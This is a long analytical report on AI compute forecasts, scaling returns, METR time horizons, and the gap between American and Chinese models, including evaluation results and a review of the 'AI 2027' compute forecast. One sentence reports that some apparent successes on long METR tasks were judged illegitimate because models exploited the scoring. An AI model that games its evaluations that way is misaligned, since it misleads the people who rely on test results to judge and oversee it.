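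The table shows what these numbers imply for two labs with equal staff, if one always has ten times as much compute and neither learns from the other.

| What produces better methods | Advantage in methods | Advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that compute can buy | 1× | 10× |
| Two thirds labour, one third experiments | 2× | 21× |
| Experiments only | 9× | 89× |

If progress in methods depends only on experiments, a compute lead counts almost twice, because it also leads to better methods. If progress also depends on researchers' labour, the lead counts about 1.3 times. In practice, labs also copy published methods and hire each other's researchers, which reduces the advantage in methods.

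Labs' spending suggests that experiments matter a lot. Although MiniMax and Zhipu could learn a lot from other labs' work, they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Small experiments can't always replace large ones. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Some useful ideas also show their benefits only at larger scale. For example, training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, because the model was too weak to benefit.

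*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, and got opposite answers from two versions of its model. In the basic version, researchers' labour is a good substitute for compute. In the version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. The study had too little data to settle which version is right.

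The best argument against a strong compute bottleneck is that labs have made progress through better data. Labs may be able to test a good set of practice problems without a frontier-scale run. Cunningham and colleagues propose a simple survey in which labs ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the compute, twice the staff, or both. Until someone publishes such answers, the middle row of the table is a reasonable guess for labs that keep their methods secret.

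If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, automated researchers will speed up progress less than you would expect from their numbers.

### Ability in 2025 and 2026

The best models have improved faster since they began to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, almost exactly on that trend.

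More training compute alone doesn't explain the change. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scores 12 points higher. Grok 4 had the largest known training run but scores slightly below OpenAI's o3, which came out three months earlier.

The faster progress may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. But that measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

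METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

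Time horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023, according to METR (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a current estimate of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, or about sevenfold growth a year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026.

METR has too few tasks that the best models can't do, so it now has trouble measuring those models and considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, for example because the model had exploited the scoring. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. The trend is therefore better evidence of how quickly models are improving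 than of how much of a real job they can do.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a model's time horizon grows with training compute to the power 0.454, so ten times as much compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if methods stay the same. They got this figure from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope fits both families fairly well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the trend flattens somewhat at the highest compute levels.

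In the full model, better methods come only from experiments, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. If compute grows half as fast (on a logarithmic scale), so do time horizons. If the model also includes researchers' labour, the growth of time horizons slows by 45% instead of 50%.

The paper then applies OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its own spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its earlier rate. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. A one-week horizon would arrive two years late, or seven if returns to compute diminish as the flattening suggests.

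Those dates already look too late. At METR's current rate of growth, horizons would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) around mid-2027, before the forecast slowdown in spending begins. Horizons have grown about sevenfold a year, while OpenAI's total compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, so the strict link between horizons and compute doesn't fit the era of reasoning models very well.

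The direction of compute's effect on AI progress is more certain than its size. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. OpenAI's power capacity forecast implies that compute growth will slow earlier than the 2025 spending forecast implies, with compute only about doubling in 2027. If compute kept growing at that rate, the model predicts that time horizons would eventually only double each year too. Most of this slowdown in time horizons would come after 2027, because labs need time to train models on new chips.

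A lab can postpone the slowdown by giving training runs a larger share of its chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. In 2025, Epoch AI thought this could keep the compute used in the largest runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 has come from longer runs, which will soon reach their maximum useful length.

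### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a different scaling law. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 40%, has a ceiling of 70%, and reaches the halfway point of 55% after 10,000 chip-hours, with B equal to 1.

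| Chip-hours | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% |

Increasing compute from 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours would add 12 points, but the next tenfold increase, to 1 million, would add only about 2.

The formula comes from more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). In these experiments, a larger model matched a smaller one's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A lab that can do more pre-training therefore also gets more from its reinforcement learning.

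Most runs stop well before the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a simpler law, in which every doubling of compute improves performance by the same amount, fits most runs about equally well. In mathematics, it reliably predicts the result of using up to twice as much compute. Results in programming and planning vary more. Labs can't use either formula to predict whether ten times as much compute will still produce worthwhile gains.

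Growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning is likely to slow. Suppose a lab spends 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases total compute by 9%. Going from 10 to 100 units increases the total by 82%, and going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by 5.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay, predicts for this reason that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Labs may already have put about as much effort into reinforcement learning as into pre-training for the best models of late 2025, so they probably can no longer scale up reinforcement learning without a large increase in total compute. But the ECI showed no slowdown through September 2026. Better practice problems and larger base models may have compensated by making training more efficient or raising the limit on what it can achieve.

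### Returns to longer reasoning

A lab can also spend more compute each time a model answers, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. Reasoning models combine this with reinforcement learning, so their early gains reflect both. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 on the ECI. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 8 to 15 points, this gain is equivalent to training with three to seven times as much compute.

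OpenAI's Pro versions use more compute on each answer than the standard versions do, so comparing the two comes closer to isolating the effect of extra reasoning.

| Model | Standard ECI | Pro ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The gain has grown to 3 points, or about two and a half months of progress at the current pace. This may mean stronger models make better use of extra reasoning, but the uncertainty intervals overlap for each pair, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how much more compute the Pro versions use.

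Extra compute improves a model more when it is used for training than at run time. Using a 2023 study, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that raising a model's score by one ECI point takes about 16 to 35% more run-time compute. By that estimate, a lab would need 10 to 90 times as much run-time compute to match a tenfold increase in training compute. The estimate is based on older models, and reasoning models may gain more from run-time compute.

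Longer reasoning also adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a lab pays for training only once. This limits how many users a lab can offer it to, especially if the lab is short of chips. But the cost of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*. At that rate, an answer that is ten times too expensive to offer widely today could be affordable in 12 to 17 months.

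## Why do Chinese models trail by months when Chinese labs have about a tenth of the compute?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. American labs take about a year and a half to increase their training compute tenfold, so a tenfold deficit in compute seems to imply a lag of about that length. The main reason the lag is shorter is probably that Chinese labs can quickly adopt many of the new methods American labs develop in that time. Chinese labs also seem to train on the outputs of American models, though nobody knows how much this helps.

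### How far behind are Chinese models?

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it seemed to many users as good as the best American models. On Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Other measures show a longer lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found the American models that scored just above and below K3 on two composite indices and counted the months since their release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which aren't public. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models with older closed ones on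 70 narrow cybersecurity tests, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). Epoch AI compared the two countries' best models since 2023 on its own index, the ECI.

| Measure | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes on front-end coding | Kimi K3 | None |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
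| ECI, preliminary score | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| UK AISI's narrow cybersecurity tests | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| ECI, average since 2023 | The best at each time | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI's benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The two results for V4 Pro are the clearest evidence that the choice of test matters. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones DeepSeek did badly on. The table below shows some of CAISI's results.

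| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

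V4 Pro is within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on the first three tests, but 33 to 39 points behind on the others. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are the two tests whose questions aren't public. A lab can prepare for a published test, or the test's questions can get into the training data by accident. The easier tests also leave little room for the better model to score higher. CAISI estimates that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

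This is also why gaps reported in percent mean little. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% in October, the lowest on record. But GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 3 points in the mathematics contest and by 39 in the hacking challenges, so a small gap may only show that the tests were easy.

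### Why voters see a smaller gap than hard tasks do

Voters on Arena compare individual answers. If both models handle a request well, people choose by style or appearance, so the stronger model's extra ability doesn't affect the vote. In a long task, the model has to get many steps right in a row, so small differences in reliability at each step add up.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two finished in six and seven of ten attempts.

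If every step were equally hard, a model that succeeded at each one 93% of the time would finish about one attempt in ten, while a model that succeeded 98.7% of the time would finish about two in three. A voter would rarely notice a difference of less than 6 points per step, but it is enough to explain these results.

The gap was larger still in a test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. K3 failed to run its own code on the target in all 41 tasks, while the best American models succeeded in an average of 20. But K3 may be unusually weak in cybersecurity, so these results don't show how far it trails on other long tasks.

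K3's high rank on the Artificial Analysis index has a similar explanation. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. The ECI takes more account of how hard each benchmark is, and K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, scoring below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

### Why people quote six to nine months

In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts the US lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) puts it at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Epoch AI's average and CAISI's estimate both fall in this range.

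The lag also depends on the timing of releases. It is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and grows by a day every day until the next one. K3 was about five months behind on the ECI in July. If no newer Chinese model has beaten its score, the lag is now nine to ten months.

The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) counted back to older closed models and found that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. But the open models were also 8 ECI points behind, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year.

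These figures all compare released models. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it and almost five months before K3 came out. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161, compared with 155.5 for K3. The US labs' lead is therefore probably longer than the gap between released models, unless Chinese labs hold back their models for just as long.

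### How much of a lag should a compute deficit cause?

The simplest approach is to calculate how long ago American labs had as much compute as Chinese labs have now. The table shows the results for Pilz and Khan's central estimate of the deficit and both ends of their interval.

| Compute deficit | Lag if compute grows 5× a year | Lag if compute grows 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 13 months | 16 months |
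| 10× | 17 months | 20 months |
| 18× | 22 months | 25 months |

Even the shortest of these lags is much longer than the seven or eight months that Epoch AI and CAISI measure. But the calculation assumes that a Chinese lab with a tenth of the compute also has to use methods from a year and a half ago.

Suppose instead that growth in compute and better methods each multiply effective compute by five every year, so that together they multiply it by 25. A Chinese lab with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would then have a tenth of the effective compute, which would put it only 8.6 months behind American labs. The previous chapter's figures, based on ECI scores, imply a similar lag of seven to thirteen months for a tenfold difference in training compute.

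An eight-month lag is therefore about what to expect if Chinese labs have a tenth of the compute and the same methods. K3's lag is harder to explain. Cunningham estimates that its pre-training used only about a twentieth of the compute of Grok 4, which is a year older. If the best American models of July 2026 used 50 times as much compute as K3, it should have been about 15 months behind them, but on the ECI it was only about five months behind.

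### Shared methods and cheaper research

Chinese labs adopt new methods quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. OpenAI hadn't published how it trained its model, but it had shown that the approach worked, which saved others from spending years on worse approaches. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that research on this kind of reasoning needs very few chips and depends mostly on ideas.

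As described earlier, MiniMax and Zhipu don't spend most of their research compute budgets on final training runs, which suggests that followers can't skip most failed experiments. But OpenAI spent 23 to 35 times as much on research compute, so the Chinese labs ran far fewer experiments than OpenAI did. They seem to do the same kind of research as the leaders on a much smaller scale, and the leaders' results help them choose what to try.

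There is little evidence that Chinese labs make up for their shortage by putting a larger share of their chips into a few large runs, since the gap between the largest known training runs is at least as large as the gap in chips. Liang has complained that too many Chinese companies build their own base models, which spreads the country's resources thinly and wastes some of them. DeepSeek is more focused and doesn't work on video generation or 3D models, because Liang thinks they have little to do with the limits of intelligence.

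### Are Chinese models more efficient?

Chinese labs design their models to need less arithmetic. K3 uses under 4% of its weights for each token. Cunningham explains that Meituan's LongCat 2.0 processes only part of the earlier text at each step and stores common token patterns in a block of 135 billion weights, so it can look up some results instead of calculating them.

It is less clear that these models are more efficient than American ones, because American labs keep their designs secret. CAISI compared what users paid to solve the same tasks with V4 Pro and with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This advantage is far smaller than a factor of ten. Prices also depend on each company's profit margin as well as its costs. Liang says that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover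 the cost of its hardware in ten months.

K3 may even be less efficient to run than American models. According to scaling01, it generally reasons less efficiently. It may also be larger than Opus 4.8, with 2.8 trillion weights to Opus's reported 1.5 trillion or so. Efficient design therefore explains how a lab can train such a model with few chips, but it probably doesn't explain why K3 is only a few months behind American models whose developers have also worked hard on efficiency.

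### Distillation from American models

A lab can distil another lab's stronger model by training its own model on the stronger model's answers or by using the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. Either way, the lab gets some of the benefit of the other lab's compute without paying for the training.

Anthropic says it has repeatedly traced such activity to Chinese labs, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, The Decoder reports. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter controls on them, but it is also the company best placed to see what its customers do. Some Chinese labs have probably distilled American models, but it is much harder to tell from outside how much this improved their own models.

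The Decoder cites K3's poor cybersecurity results as some support for the accusation. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a lab that copied their answers would get fewer examples of hacking than of ordinary programming. This fits K3's strengths and weaknesses, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into training K3 to hack.

Scores on the Artificial Analysis index have also risen faster for Chinese labs than for American ones since about August to October 2025. This could be due to distillation, the general advantage of following someone else, or extra training on the kinds of task the index measures. scaling01 also notes a selection effect, because the comparison features the two Chinese labs that improved fastest.

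Distillation is difficult to prevent without making a product worse. A company can show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or close accounts that send huge numbers of similar questions. But competitors want to copy the same answers that customers pay for, and they can spread their questions over many accounts. The most reliable defence is to keep a model private or restrict who can use it, which costs the developer revenue.

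### What DeepSeek's founder said about compute

Chinese labs rarely say how many chips they have. The most detailed account is Liang's leaked conversation with potential investors in May 2026, a transcript of which spread online in July. DeepSeek didn't confirm that the transcript was authentic, according to Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. But an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told a Chinese newspaper that it was genuine, according to 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. DeepSeek also suspended its second funding round after the leak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*.

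The transcript is therefore probably genuine, but it may not be entirely accurate. Liang was raising money to spend on chips, so he had a reason to emphasise how much DeepSeek could do with more of them.

According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. That is roughly 8,000 B300e, less than half the 20,000 B300e assumed for DeepSeek in the earlier training-run estimates, though the company may have bought more since. DeepSeek had already released V4 in April, so it must have developed that model with even fewer chips, unless it rented some.

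Liang blamed almost the whole gap with the United States on compute. He said DeepSeek still believes in scaling and stops only because it runs out of chips. He attributed even the difference in talent to the difference in compute.

His estimates of the lag were less consistent. In a single answer he mentioned 6 to 12 months, 12 months, 12 to 18 months and two years, and said that DeepSeek had a twentieth of America's compute. With shared methods and the growth rates assumed above, a twentyfold deficit would cause a lag of about 11 months, which is within the range he gave.

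He also said that the world's largest models use about 800 billion weights for each token, while Chinese models use tens of billions. He said DeepSeek would need 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s to train a model that size, and couldn't afford it even if it spent 50 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion). The 800 billion figure is a competitor's guess, because American labs don't publish theirs. The claim about affordability looks exaggerated, since 50,000 B300s at $4 per chip-hour would cost about $1.8 billion for a year. He may have been including the cost of earlier experiments and of serving the model afterwards, or the higher prices that Chinese buyers pay.

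Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance don't appear to have said anything as specific. Meituan has said memory was the main bottleneck in training LongCat 2.0, which is a complaint about the quality of its chips more than their number.

### Why the lag could grow in 2027

American labs are adding chips faster than Chinese labs can, and the November rule on rentals may take away some of the chips that Chinese labs use now. But having fewer chips wouldn't by itself lengthen the lag much. If Chinese labs kept up with American methods, an increase in the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 10 to 15 would add about a month and a half to the lag, and an increase to 20 would add two and a half months.

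The lag could grow much more if a compute lead also speeds up research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of ability. If neither lab learned from the other, the Chinese lab would make about six months' worth of the American lab's progress each year, so the lag would grow by nearly six months a year. It would grow faster with a tenfold lead.

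That hasn't happened since 2023, presumably because Chinese labs have kept learning from American ones. Measures against distillation and better protection of trade secrets could therefore matter more in 2027 than another few hundred thousand chips. Parrack similarly argues that the American lead in models is worth little if China can distil the models, steal their weights or copy the methods behind them. But American labs can't easily hide which kinds of training work, since anyone can see what their products do.

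### Why it might not grow

Chinese labs have not yet used all the compute they have. ByteDance's rented cluster was due to reach full size only this summer, and a 90-day run on a fifth of it could use 28 times as much compute as K3's pre-training. With the methods behind K3, that might add 12 to 22 points on the ECI, or around a year or more of progress at the current rate. ByteDance may have other plans for the chips, and its providers need licences by February 17 to keep serving it, but it has had several months to train such a model.

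Labs can also improve a model considerably without another large training run. At the end of July, three months after previewing V4 Flash, DeepSeek released an update that changed only the model's post-training. Cunningham reports that, according to DeepSeek, the new version substantially outperforms the preview of the larger V4 Pro on several agent and coding benchmarks. Huawei's chips are relatively good at much of the post-training work, so Chinese labs could continue it even if they lost their rented Nvidia chips.

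Liang expects developers to accept within a year that the software for Chinese chips is good enough. He argues that AI can now write much of the code that once tied developers to Nvidia, which leaves production capacity as the bottleneck. He is probably right that software is becoming less of an obstacle, but better software doesn't increase the supply of memory or chips. Dan Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to competing with the best American ones.

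Estimates differ on whether the gap is narrowing. Clark reports that UK AISI found open models' lag in cybersecurity had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's estimate of open models' lag rose from three months to four. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on the ECI.

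American labs could also slow down. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Such delays shorten the visible lag even if Chinese labs don't speed up.

### What to look for in early 2027

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI in September 2026. If the lag stays at its average of seven months, a Chinese model should reach that score around April 2027.

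scaling01's trend for Chinese models is slower. It reaches 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview, in early March, with a range from late December to mid-June. At the usual 14 points a year, Chinese models would then reach 166 around July, ten months after GPT-6 Astra. If the best Chinese model is still below 161 in mid-June, the lag will have grown to more than 14 months. One release won't be enough to tell, because the uncertainty in K3's score alone was worth almost four months of progress.

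Results on unpublished tests and long tasks would be more informative than Arena votes. If distillation has contributed a lot and American labs restrict it, Chinese models should fall behind first in skills that come mainly from post-training, such as agent work, because a lab can redo post-training within months. A loss of rented chips would take longer to show, because most models released before April will have been pre-trained in 2026, on chips that Chinese labs could still rent.

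## How accurate were earlier forecasts of compute?

The best-known forecast of AI compute, published in April 2025, was about 10% too low for both the world's stock and OpenAI's at the end of that year. Forecasts for China were much less accurate. One put legal H200 imports in 2026 at 24 times the number that had arrived by August, and most forecasts of Huawei's output were too low.

### How the "AI 2027" forecast worked

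The April 2025 forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress written by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) multiplied two growth rates to forecast growth in the world's AI compute.

Dean expected chip efficiency, the compute that a given area of silicon provides, to keep growing 1.35-fold a year. Nvidia's plans seemed to fit this. Dean expected a Rubin chip, about three years after the H100, to be six times as fast with 2.4 times as much silicon, which would make it 2.5 times as efficient.

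The other is chip output, measured by area of silicon. Dean expected it to grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers might double their capacity for both every year, but newer chips are harder to make, which would reduce the gain by a factor of 1.2. Dean didn't expect wafers to run short before 2028, because AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's relevant production lines in 2023.

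Together, the two rates imply that the world's compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year. Dean also expected the leading lab's share of that compute to grow 1.5-fold a year, so the lab's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. Dean used OpenAI as the example of a leading lab.

### Comparing like with like

Dean's H100e is in effect the same unit as Epoch AI's, although Dean defines it by total processing performance instead of 8-bit speed.

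Dean's stock figures count chips produced, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips delivered, whether or not they are running yet. The right comparison for the end of 2025 is therefore the 20 million H100e sold, not the 12 to 16 million in operation. Dean also excludes chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance. Applying that cutoff strictly would remove about 0.9 million H100e from Epoch AI's count, mainly H20s and some older Google and Amazon chips.

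The table compares the forecast with later estimates. The figures for the end of 2026 are projections. Those for the world total assume that the stock grew by a factor of between 2.6 (the latest yearly rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*) and 3 (the rate in 2025).

| Quantity | Forecast, April 2025 | Later estimate | Estimate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million | 1.1 |
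| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 50–60 million | 1.3–1.5 |
| World stock, end of 2027 | 100 million | Not yet known | |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.74 million | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, end of 2026 | 5.3 million | 5–7 million | 0.9–1.3 |
| Leading lab, end of 2027 | 15–20 million | 12–14 million or more (OpenAI's plan) | 0.6–0.9 |
| OpenAI's share, end of 2025 | 9% | 9% | 1.0 |
| China's share, end of 2025 | about 12% | 10–14% | 0.8–1.2 |
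| China's share, end of 2026 | about 12% | 7–10% | 0.6–0.8 |
| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ (largest known) | 0.13 |

### The world total

The forecast for the end of 2025 looks better than it was because it started from too high a stock and assumed too little growth, and these errors partly cancelled. Dean started from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, including about 2 million from before 2023, while the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production* add up to only about 6.9 million. Because of the higher starting point, the stock had to grow only 2.1-fold in 2025 to match the forecast, but by Epoch AI's count it grew 2.9-fold. New sales are a fairer test. Dean expected 11 million H100e in 2025, about 15% less than the roughly 13 million that Epoch AI's figures imply.

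The later estimates can change too. Epoch AI's first count, published in January 2026 in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was just over 15 million H100e. Its data for Nvidia and Google stopped around the end of October, so anyone who graded the forecast against it then could have concluded that the forecast was too high.

Much of the error seems to come from spending. Dean forecast that AI data centre spending would grow about 1.5-fold a year in 2025 and 2026, and compute per dollar about 1.4-fold. Epoch AI found that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was growing 1.7-fold a year, and estimates that performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two growth rates gives annual compute growth of 2.1-fold in the forecast and 2.5-fold in practice. Dean expected spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, but by May 2026 Epoch AI expected it to approach that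 rate in 2026.

The world probably reached 40 million H100e in August or September, three or four months earlier than Dean forecast. The stock has to grow only 1.7- to 2-fold next year to reach the 100 million forecast for the end of 2027. That forecast will therefore probably be too low as well, unless chip sales slow sharply.

### The leading labs

Dean's figures for OpenAI have held up well. Dean projected that the leading lab would spend $16 billion on compute in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026, though another table in the same forecast gives $12.5 billion and $30 billion. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Dean also expected the leading lab to use about 10 GW by December 2027, and OpenAI's own forecast is "low double-digit" gigawatts.

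The growth forecast was less accurate than these levels suggest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, while Dean forecast 3.4-fold growth from a higher starting point. At 3.4-fold a year, OpenAI would reach about 18 million H100e at the end of 2027. Its power forecast implies 12 to 14 million with Blackwell chips, so reaching 18 million would require many of the more efficient Rubin chips.

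The division of compute among the other labs was harder to predict. Dean expected xAI to use all its own chips and to have 12% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, up from 2%. Instead, xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which left it with about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, about 3% of the chips sold by then. Anthropic gained what xAI gave up, so the rental hardly affected the total for American labs.

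### Why training runs fell short

Dean expected a leading lab to finish a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, used an eighth of that. Labs now rarely disclose their training compute, so the real shortfall may be smaller.

The labs had about as many chips as Dean expected, so a shortage can't explain the gap. They seem to have used the chips differently than Dean assumed. Dean assumed that OpenAI put 40% of its compute into training runs and only 4 to 5% into research experiments. OpenAI's actual spending suggests nearly the reverse. By the earlier estimate, final training runs take only about 5% of its compute, and experiments take much more.

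A forecaster can get the number of chips nearly right and still be wrong by a factor of eight about the largest training run. Any estimate of training runs from chip stocks could be wrong in the same way, including those made with the calculations in the earlier chapter on training.

### China's share

Dean expected China's share of the world's compute to stay at about 12%, counting chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's compute is in China. Chips rented in other countries might add 1 to 2 percentage points, so the forecast was close for the end of 2025.

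ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's compute, one based on chip supply and the other on the compute that China's models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the chips sold by then. Their agreement offers limited reassurance because the demand-side estimate depends heavily on assumed utilisation. It divides a minimum of 558,000 H100e by an assumed utilisation of 20% across the whole fleet. At 40%, the result would be 1.4 million. ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is right to within a factor of ten.

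China's share has probably fallen since. Adding this year's Chinese chips, smuggled chips and ByteDance's large rented cluster to a stock of 2.0 to 2.8 million H100e gives 4.3 to 5.1 million, or 7 to 10% of the world's total. Both of Rhodium Group's policy scenarios for 2027 also imply a share below 12%. If the US keeps 72% of the world's compute, China would have about 6% under strict enforcement and 10% with access through American cloud companies.

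Dean also expected China to combine its chips in a single national effort, which would raise the share of the world's compute that China uses for frontier AI from 2 or 3% to 12% by the end of 2027. So far, that hasn't happened. Pilz and Khan estimate that China's five largest developers together have about 1.6 million H100e, still 3% of the world's total.

### How the scenario's other predictions did

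*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario after the first year. For each measurable prediction, it compares the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so 12 months of predicted progress took about 18 months. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

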